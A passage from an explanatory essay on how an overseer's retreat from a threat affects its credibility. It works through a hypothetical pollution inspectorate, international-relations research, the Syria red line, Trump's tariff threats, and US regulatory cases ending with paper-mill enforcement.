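Distrust could also spread to the inspectorate's promises, although Sartori's theory is about threats. If the manager believed he had a 10% chance of closure even after complying, the credibility needed to deter him would rise to 32.5%. After one retreat, the threat's credibility is 28%, so that doubt alone would be enough to make him violate.

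Observers may also decide that the overseer made the threat without thinking it through. In 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". When the Syrian government used them about a year later, Obama chose a diplomatic settlement over force. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023), in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, note that the remark was reportedly unscripted and followed a series of rushed meetings. They argue that observers discount a threat if the leader seems not to have considered the downsides of carrying it out. Their evidence is a pilot experiment, which they describe as only suggestive.

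A hasty threat may be less credible from the start, but abandoning it may also reveal less about a leader's resolve, since a resolute leader might have made the same mistake. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, reports that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, saw Obama's inaction as prudence rather than weakness.

### The director or the inspectorate

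Suppose the director who backed down twice retires. Whether the successor inherits the 21% depends on whether the managers think they were observing a person or an institution. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested this question on countries and their leaders in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*.

In August 2014 the researchers recruited 1,804 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, and whether its present leader had been in charge at the time. They also varied whether the leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country had the stronger military. Each participant then estimated the chance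 that A would back down this time.

Participants thought A was 80% likely to stand firm if it had done so before, and 35% likely if it had backed down. This 45-point gap was about the same whichever country was stronger. In the inspectorate example, two interventions would raise credibility to 87% and two retreats would lower it to 21%, a gap of 66 points. Past behavior therefore changed the participants' estimates less than the manager's, though part of the difference comes from the answer scale, which had five bands that the researchers converted to values between 10% and 90%.

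Much of the reputation survived a change of leader. When the leader had complete control, past behaviour shifted estimates by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 if a new one had taken over. When the leader had very little control, the shift under a new leader was larger, about 35 points. Some 16 points still depended on the same person being in charge, so even leaders known to be nearly powerless had a personal reputation.

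In February 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a war game at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. This was a harder test because participants had much more to go on than a few sentences about past behaviour. They still put the chance that Iran would stand firm at 66% if it had stood firm before and 32% if it had backed down. Changing the leader mattered less than in the abstract story, by 11 points for a leader with a lot of influence and 5 for one with little.

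The managers could use these proportions as a rough guide. Two retreats took 34 points off the inspectorate's credibility. If the old director decided on closures alone, a little over half of that loss would pass to the successor, who would start at about 36%. If a permanent board makes the decisions, about 70% of the loss would pass on, and the successor would start at about 32%. Both figures are above the plant's usual threshold, so the managers might comply again for a time. Going by the Iran results, the successor would inherit more of the loss.

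Renshon and colleagues studied how members of the public judge countries, so the exact figures may not apply to plant managers or foreign ministers. They expect leaders to draw sharper distinctions than the public did, since leaders are better informed and have more at stake, but their experiments did not test this. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, another survey experiment, finds that the state's reputation and its interest in the disputed issue consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve, in combination with what the leader then said and did.

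Time may weaken a reputation even if nobody retires. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, an article from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that researchers generally assume reputations fade but do not know how quickly. An assessor who gives an old retreat less weight is therefore guessing how much less to give it.

### Whether opponents draw the inference at all

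All of these estimates assume that the manager treats a retreat as evidence about the inspectorate. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that opponents usually don't treat a state's retreat this way. He drew on a finding from social psychology that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike in others to character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. As *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises the argument, an opponent welcomes a retreat, so it attributes the retreat to the situation and doesn't expect another. But when a state stands firm, its opponent dislikes this, so it attributes the firmness to character and expects more of the same.

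Under this argument, allies draw the opposite conclusions. An ally that sees its protector back down blames weak character, but if the protector stands firm, the ally assumes that circumstances left the protector little choice.

Mercer's manager thinks a resolute inspectorate would have been just as likely to back down as an irresolute one, so after any retreat his estimate that the inspectorate is resolute stays at 55%. If the inspectorate closes his plant, he updates in the ordinary way and his estimate rises to 77%. Anglers downstream, who rely on the inspectorate to keep the river clean, would cut their estimate to 28% after a retreat and leave it at 55% after a closure. An overseer that listened mainly to the people who rely on it would therefore greatly overestimate how much of its power to deter it had lost.

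Mercer based the argument on a series of crises before the First World War, and later added the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes a 2013 article in which Mercer writes that when North Korea attacked the South in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake. But the French feared that American resolve would start a major war over unimportant territory, according to a further passage in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*. The episode shows that an overseer can badly misjudge what its allies think of it. It's weaker evidence that retreats are harmless, because the United States went on to fight.

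Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is a better test, and it goes against Mercer. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe how the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia that it would negotiate rather than fight. Britain instead sent a fleet. By Mercer's account, Argentina should have put an opponent's past concessions down to circumstance, but its government wrongly took them as a sign of how little Britain cared about its remaining colonies.

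The Falklands case also suggests why such inferences are easy to miss. Once a government has concluded from old retreats that its opponent cares little about an issue, it can talk about the opponent's interests without mentioning the retreats again. The discussion of Britain's past behaviour took place before the invasion, so a historian who read only papers from the crisis itself would find no direct sign of it. Statistical tests by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also count against Mercer's claim about retreats.

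The economist would object that Mercer's manager is discarding useful evidence. The political scientist Dale Copeland had a different objection, which NIDS explains in terms of alliances. Mercer never establishes whom observers count as "other", and a state that sees a long-standing ally as part of its own team might give it credit for standing firm. The line is even less clear in regulation, where a manager may have worked with the same inspectors for years and may not think of them as opponents.

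Recent survey evidence supports part of Mercer's argument. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 13,051 people surveyed in 11 countries in 2022, those who felt more negatively about China thought it more resolved. This fits the idea that people attribute an opponent's toughness to its character, although the survey can't show whether the negative feeling or the belief about resolve came first.

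An assessor can run the calculation with credibility at 28% and again at 55%. After one retreat, the plant complies at its usual gain with either figure, so the dispute about Mercer doesn't affect the result. The choice of figure starts to matter when the gain rises to 3, or after a second retreat.

### Questions for the assessor

The order matters here, because a mistake about what happened will distort every number that follows.

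1. What did the overseer threaten, and did it fail to do it? Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese officials warned of dire consequences, and a newspaper editor raised the possibility of shooting down the plane. China let the visit go ahead and then fired missiles into the surrounding sea. As Chubb and colleagues note, some observers took this as proof of resolve and others as a failure to follow through.

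2. How likely was each type of overseer to back down in those circumstances? The ratio between the two answers matters more than either number. If the overseer gave a reason, the assessor should use only as much of it as the watched party could check.

3. Who saw the retreat, and how do they regard the overseer? The watched party's estimate is the one that determines whether it violates. Complaints from the overseer's allies are a poor substitute for it.

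4. Did the observers learn about the overseer's resolve, its honesty or its judgement? If they learned mainly that it bluffs, its next letter is worth little, but they may still expect it to act on some violations without one.

5. Are the same people still making the decisions? If not, the assessor should carry over only part of the loss, and less of it where one person used to decide alone.

6. How similar is the next case? Britain's retreats suggested something about how it would treat a distant colony, and much less about how it would respond to an attack on Britain itself. In the same way, a retreat over solvent at one plant is good evidence about solvent at the next plant and weaker evidence about asbestos.

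7. What will the watched party gain from its next violation? The assessor should use the highest gain that is likely to arise before the overseer next has a chance to act. At 28% credibility the plant complies in an ordinary month, but a modest extra order is enough to change the manager's mind.

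## Comparing the estimate with evidence from states and laboratory games

In the inspectorate example, one retreat cut the threat's credibility from 55% to 28%. If the people an overseer watches reason at all like the plant manager, an overseer that backs down should face more violations afterwards. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in government archives, in two centuries of military disputes, and in laboratory games played by paid students. They still disagree about how strong it is, and a few doubt that it exists outside the laboratory.

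### Khrushchev's deadlines

In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, and said he would otherwise hand control of their supply routes to East Germany. He let the deadline pass without doing so. In 1961 he set a new deadline and dropped that one too. If retreats destroy credibility, Western governments should have taken Soviet threats much less seriously by October 1962, when the two sides confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

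In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, the political scientist Daryl Press used American and British archives from the Berlin and Cuban crises to study how officials predicted what the Soviets would do. He found that they based their predictions on the Soviet Union's current power and its interest in the issue, not on its conduct in earlier crises. He concluded that Soviet credibility grew between 1958 and 1962 despite years of threats that came to nothing. Yet the same officials worried constantly about their own reputation.

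In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) reached a similar conclusion about Nazi Germany. During the crises of the 1930s, German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press collected his cases in a 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, a 2015 article that defends Schelling against critics such as Press, the leaders in the book never referred to an adversary's past behaviour when they decided whether to believe its current threat. A passage from the book, quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva, limits the claim to crises, when leaders concentrate on the "here and now".

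The officials Press studied were behaving sensibly if they could see the Soviet Union's costs and stakes for themselves. In the reputation models, a record is useful only because the overseer's type is hidden. A manager who had read the inspectorate's legal budget and the minister's instructions could work out whether a closure would leave the inspectorate at −3 or −6, and would have little use for its record.

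The growth in Soviet credibility is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose the inspectorate backs down twice and then wins a much larger legal budget. The manager may now fear closure more than he did before the first retreat, but he would fear it even more if the inspectorate had closed two plants instead of backing down. To measure how much Khrushchev's retreats hurt his credibility, we would have to compare him with a Khrushchev who grew just as strong and carried out his threats. Press's better evidence is that officials didn't mention the retreats.

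### Looking before the crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, object to studies like Press's on the grounds that officials who discuss only an opponent's interests may still be relying on its past retreats, as Argentine officials did before the Falklands invasion.

*Revisiting Reputation* also gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who doubted before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 that the United States would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. He had formed this opinion over two decades in which the Americans left Lebanon after some of their marines died there in 1983, stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, pulled out of Somalia, and fought over Kosovo in 1999 in a way that kept their own losses low. Press had accepted in principle that such an inference would count as reputation, but the paper objects that in practice he mostly looked for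 explicit references to earlier crises.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's other objection is that studying only what happens during a crisis can miss the effect of a government's record. By the time a crisis begins, each government has already taken the other's record into account and is busy with new information such as troop movements and diplomatic messages. A bad record matters earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute, and it also affects how much the government demands. A manager who has seen the inspectorate back down might discharge five times the limit instead of twice the limit, and the inspectorate might then act after all. Someone who studied only that confrontation would conclude that the earlier retreat had made no difference.

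For this reason they counted how often disputes began. Their data set contains 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each year and each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They defined backing down as yielding in a dispute without resorting to force. They left out stalemates, compromises and lost wars, because observers could reasonably take those as signs of either weakness or resolve. A retreat counted in full the next year and a tenth less in each year after that, until it dropped out after a decade. They assumed this rate of decline, but also tried others.

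| Comparison | How much likelier a challenge is |
|---|---|
| Country yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than 2.5 times |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes it gets into | More than twice |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it yielded to | About 1.6 times |
| Country yielded over territory last year: new challenges over territory | More than 15 times |
| Country has won no war or armed dispute in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 1.5 times |

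The second row is more reliable, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to attract a challenge. The result also held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. That comparison rules out lasting differences, such as an exposed border, as the explanation, but not temporary weakness. A country in a civil war might yield one year and attract a challenge the next because the war has weakened it, even if no one learned anything from its retreat.

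Repeat challenges by the same opponent account for only part of the effect. A government that has just won a concession may come back for more because it knows what worked, or because the quarrel was never settled. But governments outside the dispute, which had no such history with the country that yielded, were also about 60% more likely to challenge it.

Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers found a pattern similar to the territorial one in disputes over who should govern a country, but not in disputes over policy, possibly because policy disputes are so varied. An inspectorate's quarrel over a discharge limit is probably more like a policy dispute than a border war, so a regulator shouldn't use the figure of 15, or even the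 figure of two, without better evidence from its own field.

A change of leader had no detectable effect on whether threats were still believed after backing down. In the survey experiments by Renshon and colleagues, by contrast, participants judged a new leader only partly by the predecessor's record.

"More than twice as likely" can't be converted back into a specific loss of credibility. After one retreat by the inspectorate, the gain above which the plant violates fell from 7.3 to 2.3. Violations would double if orders worth between 2.3 and 7.3 were as common as orders worth more than 7.3. If orders in that range were rare, the same loss of credibility would produce hardly any new violations. A doubling could therefore follow from a large or small loss of credibility, depending on the temptations the watched parties face.

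The doubling also starts from a low base. If each of ten neighbours had a 1% chance of challenging a country in a given year, and a retreat raised this to 2%, the country's chance of facing at least one challenge that year would rise from about 10% to 18%, so it would still probably face none.

### The sceptics' reply

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had criticised, answered them in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016). She pointed out that they define a reputation for resolve as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but measure only how disputes ended and whether new ones followed. To infer beliefs from those outcomes, a reader has to assume that governments all draw the same lesson from a dispute, whether it was a war or an argument over fishing rights, and apply it for years afterwards.

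She is right about the measurement. But she goes too far when she says the study shows only that states which are good at winning disputes end up in fewer of them, because its main measure is whether a country gave in without fighting. A related problem matters more here: the study counts a country as having backed down if it yields to a neighbour's demand, even if it never threatened to do anything. The results are therefore better evidence of what a country loses by looking irresolute than of what it loses by failing to carry out a threat.

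Pfundstein Chamberlain's own evidence comes from threats the United States made during crises to get other states to change their conduct. By her count, the United States carried out every such threat that a target defied between 1945 and 2007, yet after the Cold War the threats failed more often than not. Following through every time was evidently not enough to make weaker states give in.

But that record contains no retreats, so an overseer can't use it to learn how much harm a retreat would have done. Finding out would require looking at what happened after some broken threats.

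Her explanation for the failures is more useful. She distinguishes between the willingness to start military action, to bear the losses once it is under way, and to inflict heavy violence on the opponent. Saddam expected the Americans to attack in 2003 but resisted because he thought they would stop before removing him. A plant manager could likewise be certain that the inspectorate will lock the gates on 1 March and break the rules anyway, because he expects a court to reopen them within a week. The inspectorate would be wrong to blame his defiance on its past retreats, because he believes the threat and thinks he can withstand the closure.

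Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would reply that Saddam formed his opinion of American staying power by watching Americans withdraw. On that reading, the two sides agree that he judged the United States by its record but disagree about which part of the record he was looking at.

### Students as overseers

A laboratory removes most of these difficulties, because the experimenter knows who saw what. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people recruited through a Princeton University laboratory play a version of the chain-store game for money. Each defender, in the overseer's role, met a series of four or eight entrants, in the role of the watched parties. Each entrant chose whether to challenge and could see how the defender had answered every earlier challenge.

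Each defender had a one-in-three chance of being "committed", meaning that its payoffs always made fighting the better choice. The others were uncommitted, like the reluctant inspectorate. An uncommitted defender earned 160 points for yielding to a challenge, 70 for fighting it, and 300 if the entrant stayed out. Entrants knew the odds but not which type they were facing.

An uncommitted defender therefore earned 90 fewer points by fighting than by giving way, but earned 140 more from each later potential entrant who stayed out than from one who entered unopposed. Fighting raised the defender's total if it deterred even one extra entrant.

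In theory, an uncommitted defender facing eight entrants should always fight the first three, who should expect this and stay out. With only four entrants, the defender has less future business to protect and should sometimes yield from the start, and about 36% of entrants should challenge a defender who has not yet backed down. The 36% is the rate at which the defender's expected gain from fighting equals its loss. A defender who fights loses 90 but has a 64% chance of gaining 140 because the next entrant stays out, and 64% of 140 is about 90.

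| | Theory, four entrants | Theory, eight entrants | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant challenges | About 36% of the time | Never | Over 80% with four entrants, and a similar share with eight |
| Uncommitted defender fights the first entrant | Sometimes | Always | Most yielded, and more of them did so with eight entrants |
| Uncommitted defender fights late in the series | Less and less often | Less and less often | Many kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant |

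Once a defender had backed down, most later entrants challenged, though slightly fewer than in Kreps and Wilson's model, where all of them do. From the third encounter on, entrants mostly stayed out if the defender had no record of backing down. Defenders who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more in later ones.

When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single entrant, and so no later ones to deter, uncommitted defenders fought only 8% of the time, so enjoyment of fighting does not explain why they fought when more entrants were to follow.

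The most surprising result was that nearly half the defenders ignored the future and never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterwards that they had picked 160 every time because it is more than 70. Others understood the game well, and one advised future players to fight first because later opponents "will think you're strong". Over four repetitions the uncommitted defenders learned to fight early more often, but in the eight-entrant game they still yielded to the first entrant about half the time.

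The early entrants may have guessed that many defenders would back down. Some also resented that staying out earned them 95 points and the defender 300.

These results suggest that the inspectorate with 20 plants could be challenged at its first deadline. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a 10% chance that the inspectorate was resolute was enough to make every manager but the last comply. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, the first entrants challenged even though the chance of facing a resolute opponent was one in three. An overseer with no record should expect somebody to test it and decide how it will respond before it sends the first letter.

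Like Kreps and Wilson's model, the experiment leaves out innocent reasons for backing down. Tingley and Walter also warn against treating undergraduates as stand-ins for heads of government.

### What people look at when they judge resolve

Press treats past behaviour and present interests as rival explanations, but ordinary people seem to use both. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary cases that differ in several features at once. Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate the weight participants give each one. Members of the public gave considerable weight to countries' military capabilities and stakes, as Press would expect, but also to their signals and past actions.

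The participants thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, contrary to a well-known theory that elected leaders make more credible threats. A group of elite decision-makers agreed with the public on this and on how to interpret costly signals.

The design separates clues well that occur together in real crises. But participants read about past behaviour as one item in a short description, which makes it easy to use. The officials Press studied had to decide for themselves what was worth remembering, and he says they disregarded Soviet retreats. An experiment of this kind can show that people use a record when they are given one, but not how often they look for one.

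By 2020 the field had moved somewhat away from Press's view. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, describes an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, but argues that nobody has fully explained how observers form their view of a reputation.

### Syria after the 2013 attack

Both camps cite Syria as evidence. When President Obama drew the red line on 20 August 2012, he was vague about what he would do, promising only "enormous consequences" and a change in his calculations. A year and a day later, the Syrian military attacked rebel-held areas east of Damascus with sarin, a nerve gas, and killed some 1,400 people.

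Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to authorise them, which it never did. Meanwhile, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by mid-2014.

In American politics, the decision not to strike Syria has long counted as a retreat. The columnist Fareed Zakaria recalls in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now* (March 2026) that Donald Trump called it "a disaster" and that Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage". *Selling Schelling Short* instead counts the episode as a success for coercion, because Syria disarmed under the threat of air strikes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave both readings open.

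The Syrian case fits best among the settlements after partial compliance, like the wetland deal that Daniels worked on. Nobody punished Syria for crossing the line, but it gave up something of real military value. The threat may still have had force despite the doubts in Congress, because avoiding even an unlikely attack can be worth a concession.

Syria's later conduct makes the deal look less successful. In December 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported compelling evidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon there. It assigned no blame, but witnesses described helicopters, which suggested that the government was responsible. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so Syria could keep it without breaking the agreement, even though international law bans its use as a weapon. Similarly, the plant manager could stop discharging solvent and start discharging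 something the permit does not list.

In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Within days of the attack, President Trump ordered a strike on an air base with 59 cruise missiles. A year later a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed dozens more, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

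Blaming the 2017 attack on the retreat of 2013 leaves the Douma attack unexplained, since it came after an intervention. Perhaps Syria expected nothing worse than another missile strike and was willing to accept that, which would be Pfundstein Chamberlain's point about starting and sustaining. Biddle (2013), a defence analyst who testified to a House of Representatives committee three weeks after the Ghouta attack, had doubted that limited strikes that left President Assad in power would preserve American credibility. He thought that backing down had important drawbacks but was still the least bad choice.

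The wider charge is that inaction in Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in early 2014. Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign policy editor, told the journalist Julia Ioffe that the two crises "had nothing to do with one another", in an exchange quoted by Pfundstein Chamberlain. Lukyanov did not witness Putin's decision, and a Russian commentator has his own reasons to deny that American weakness explains Russian boldness. Still, the statistical evidence supports his view, since lessons from one dispute carry over best to similar disputes. A government's reluctance to punish a gas attack in a civil war is weak evidence of how it will respond when a nuclear power seizes territory. Press and his colleague Jennifer Lind had made the same objection about North Korea in May 2013, before the Ghouta attack. In a piece quoted in Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013), they wrote that it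 "strains credulity" to think Kim Jong Un would see a green light to conquer a major American ally.

### Tariff threats since 2025

President Trump's tariff threats provide a long series of threats and retreats, which Syria doesn't, and the response to each can be measured because stock markets react within minutes. On 2 April 2025 he announced tariffs of up to 50% on imports from almost every country. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 12% in four trading days, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. On 9 April he suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5% that day. On 23 May he threatened the European Union with a 50% tariff from 1 June. The index fell by 0.7%, and two days later he moved the date to July. By then the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong had coined the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out".

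The two threats differed in size and timing, so the drop from 12% to 0.7% may not reflect a loss of credibility. The first threat covered most of the world's trade with America and was about to take effect, while the second concerned one trading partner and was a week from taking effect.

If investors did stop believing the president, share prices may no longer have fallen far enough to make him back down. Suppose that a tariff, once in force, would cut share prices by 12%, and that he withdraws it if prices fall by 6% before the deadline. Investors who put the chance of the tariff at 80% mark shares down by 9.6%, and he withdraws it. After a few such retreats they put the chance at 10%. Shares then fall by only 1.2%, and the tariff goes ahead. Investors who thought this through would settle at about 50%, because shares would then fall by about 6% and he could decide either way.

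Here, disbelief in the threat reduces what the overseer would lose by intervening, which creates a feedback loop. Ordinary reputation models have no such loop, because in them a retreat doesn't change that loss.

Events in the summer of 2025 fit this account loosely. On 31 July Trump ordered tariffs of 10% to 41% on dozens of countries, which took effect a week later. The S&P 500 fell by 1.6% on 1 August, when a bad jobs report also came out, but reached a record high on 12 August. There was no market panic to stop him. However, many of the rates were lower than those of April, several large trading partners had already made deals, and company profits were strong, so investors may have been calm for reasons unrelated to his record of backing down.

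Disbelief had not permanently removed the market pressure either. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over their opposition to his plans for Greenland. The index fell by about 2% on the next trading day, and he dropped the threat the day after that. European governments were also discussing retaliation, so the market's fall may not have been the only reason he backed down.

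China retaliated against Trump's tariffs in April 2025, and in May the two governments agreed to cut their new tariffs steeply, the American ones from 145% to 30%. The European Union held back its countermeasures, and in July it accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports after Trump had threatened 30%. European negotiators had by then seen him suspend one tariff and postpone another. They still gave way, much as the plant kept complying at 28%, because they had a great deal to lose if he carried out this threat.

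## Comparing the estimate with evidence from regulators

Regulators deal with the same firms year after year, so their records should be clearer evidence of what happens after an overseer backs down than crises between states are. But whatever made the regulator back down often lasts into the following year, when it can cause new violations even if firms still believe the regulator's threats.

Suppose a recession hits the chemical plant's town, and the inspectorate lets the deadline pass to avoid adding to unemployment. The recession also leaves the plant short of cash, so for two years skipping treatment is as tempting to the manager as it was during the rush order. He violates in both years. The original credibility of 55% was too low to deter him at that gain, so he would have violated the second time even if he had learned nothing from the retreat. An outsider who saw a retreat followed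 by a second violation would probably still blame lost credibility.

An assessor can look at firms that saw the regulator back down but weren't in the same financial trouble, such as a plant in the next town with a full order book. If they start violating too, lost credibility is a more likely reason than hardship. The assessor can also check whether the first plant complies again when the recession ends. If it does, the regulator's threat is still credible enough to deter violations under ordinary temptation, although a stronger temptation, such as a rush order, may show that backing down did some damage.

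### A plan for Los Angeles

Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal government sets limits on air pollution and the states write plans for meeting them. If a state's plan falls short, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can write one itself. Daniels counts this power among his "regulatory nukes" because it overrides local government and can disrupt the lives of millions of people.

In 1972 the Los Angeles area sent the agency its plan for carbon monoxide and ozone. Local planners and the agency's junior staff assumed the agency would have to approve it, since meeting the limits seemed virtually impossible. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, rejected it because it would not meet the 1975 legal deadline. He gave the region six months to produce a better plan and said the agency would otherwise impose its own.

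Six months passed without a new plan, and the agency did nothing. Several cities, organisations and residents affected by the smog then sued, and a federal court ordered the agency to act. The agency's plan included gasoline rationing that could have cut the area's consumption by 82% by 1977. The plan caused a political uproar, Congress intervened, and the rationing never happened.

Daniels treats this as a threat carried out. Other cities could instead have concluded that the agency acted only because a court made it, and that Congress then stopped the part that would have hurt. The plan itself gave them little evidence of the agency's resolve, because a court order compels an overseer to act whether or not it wants to, and the six months of inaction were better evidence.

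Los Angeles could have missed the deadline without doubting the agency's threat, though. If complying would cost the chemical plant 60 instead of 2, the manager would violate unless he put the chance of closure above 60/66, or 91%. An overseer that demands something nearly impossible will face defiance whatever its reputation, and it will also have a good reason to back down. The later smog is therefore poor evidence that the agency's delay made its threats less credible.

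### Broadcasters and their licences

The Federal Communications Commission can punish a broadcaster with anything from a fine to the loss of its licence. In 2004, after the singer Janet Jackson's breast was exposed during the Super Bowl half-time show, the commission acted against Howard Stern, a radio host who had repeatedly broken its indecency standards. It reminded stations that they could lose their licences for serious, repeated violations. Clear Channel, which carried Stern's programme, paid $495,000 and took him off the air. Stern later moved to satellite radio, where the commission's indecency rules did not apply.

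Daniels argues that each violation the commission overlooked made its next threat harder to believe. That is plausible, but Clear Channel gave way in 2004 even though the commission had never revoked a commercial broadcaster's licence over content. The commission had also said that revocation *could* follow, without naming a date or a number of offences, so leaving another offence unpunished would not clearly show that the threat was empty. The record contains many threats that were not carried out, but few retreats as plain as the inspectorate's on 1 March.

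Like the rarity of wetland vetoes, the absence of revocations is a poor guide to the threat's force. Daniels adds the example of income tax. In 2009 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received nearly 140 million returns and recommended 1,269 prosecutions, yet most Americans paid, partly for fear of prison.

Broadcasters could see why the commission held back. Revoking a licence over a single programme would have looked disproportionate, the big networks had allies in Congress, and the constitutional protection of free speech made any penalty risky. In 2010 a federal appeals court struck down the indecency rules as too vague, so a station that became bolder afterwards may have been responding to that ruling rather than to the commission's restraint. One could also compare broadcast programmes with cable programmes, which the commission did not police for indecency. If both became cruder at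 the same rate, changing taste would be enough to explain the trend.

### Churches that asked for a penalty

The Johnson Amendment has banned charities from endorsing political candidates since 1954. A church that breaks the ban can lose its tax exemption, and with it the right to offer donors a tax deduction. During the 2004 presidential campaign, several churches publicly endorsed candidates. The IRS issued some warnings but imposed no penalties.

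In 2008 a Christian legal group, the Alliance Defense Fund, organised the first "Pulpit Freedom Sunday", the campaign in which pastors sent the IRS their sermons. 33 churches took part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the IRS opened an investigation into one of them and soon dropped it, so Daniels slightly overstates the case in saying that the agency never reacted. The IRS had also investigated 47 churches for political activity in 2004 and 44 in 2006.

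The agency may have had a good reason for dropping the case. By law, it can open an inquiry into a church only if a high-ranking official has reasonable grounds, and in 2009 a federal court in Minnesota ruled that the official who had approved another such inquiry was too junior. The ruling would have hindered even an agency determined to enforce the ban. But such an agency could have found a more senior official to sign, so this reason becomes less convincing as the years pass.

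The churches' motives also make the case harder to interpret. The organisers wanted a penalty, because a penalised church could ask the courts to declare the ban unconstitutional. A church with this aim has more reason to endorse a candidate if it believes that the agency will act. The first 33 churches are therefore no evidence that the threat had lost credibility. The several hundred taking part by 2011 are better evidence, since some of them had probably noticed that nothing happened to the first group.

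The agency had a lighter penalty than revoking an exemption, but seldom used it on churches. The National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026) notes that special taxes on the offending organisation are a more common consequence than revocation. The shortage of options between doing nothing and revocation therefore explains less about why the agency was stuck than Daniels suggests.

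Since 2025 the government has largely stopped defending the threat. Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued over the ban in August 2024, and that December the government asked the court to dismiss the case. In July 2025, under a new administration, it joined the plaintiffs in proposing a settlement that would have permanently barred the agency from enforcing the ban against the two churches. It also argued that ordinary communications during religious services do not break the law.

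On 31 March 2026 the court dismissed the case because federal law did not allow it to grant such a settlement. The Treasury and the IRS then announced that they would write guidance similar to the settlement, and the plaintiffs appealed. In September the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agreed with the plaintiffs, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026).

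The ban still applied during the November 2026 elections. Bramwell (2026), in *Chattanooga Church Pushes Republican Candidates, Possibly Violating Tax Law*, described a Tennessee megachurch that was promoting Republican candidates that summer. In October, the tax columnist Hamill (2026) wrote in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the agency was not litigating such cases.

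A pastor who endorses a candidate today does not have to infer the government's position from what happened in 2008, because the government has stated it in court. It is much as if the inspectorate's director had published the memo ruling out closures. Violations since 2025 are therefore almost no evidence of how much credibility the agency lost by retreating earlier. Because the settlement failed, a later administration could enforce the ban again, even against the two churches that sued, but it would have to persuade pastors that the agency had changed.

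### One fine and 217 paper mills

In all three of Daniels's cases, the overseer dealt with unusual targets under heavy political pressure. Paper mills are closer to the chemical plant, and there are enough of them to allow a proper comparison. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills across 23 jurisdictions. State agencies regulated most of the mills, and regional EPA offices regulated the rest.

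Each mill has a permit that limits how much solid matter and oxygen-consuming waste it may release into the water, and it must report its discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills reported 423 violations. Regulators imposed only 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations, averaging $48,000 each.

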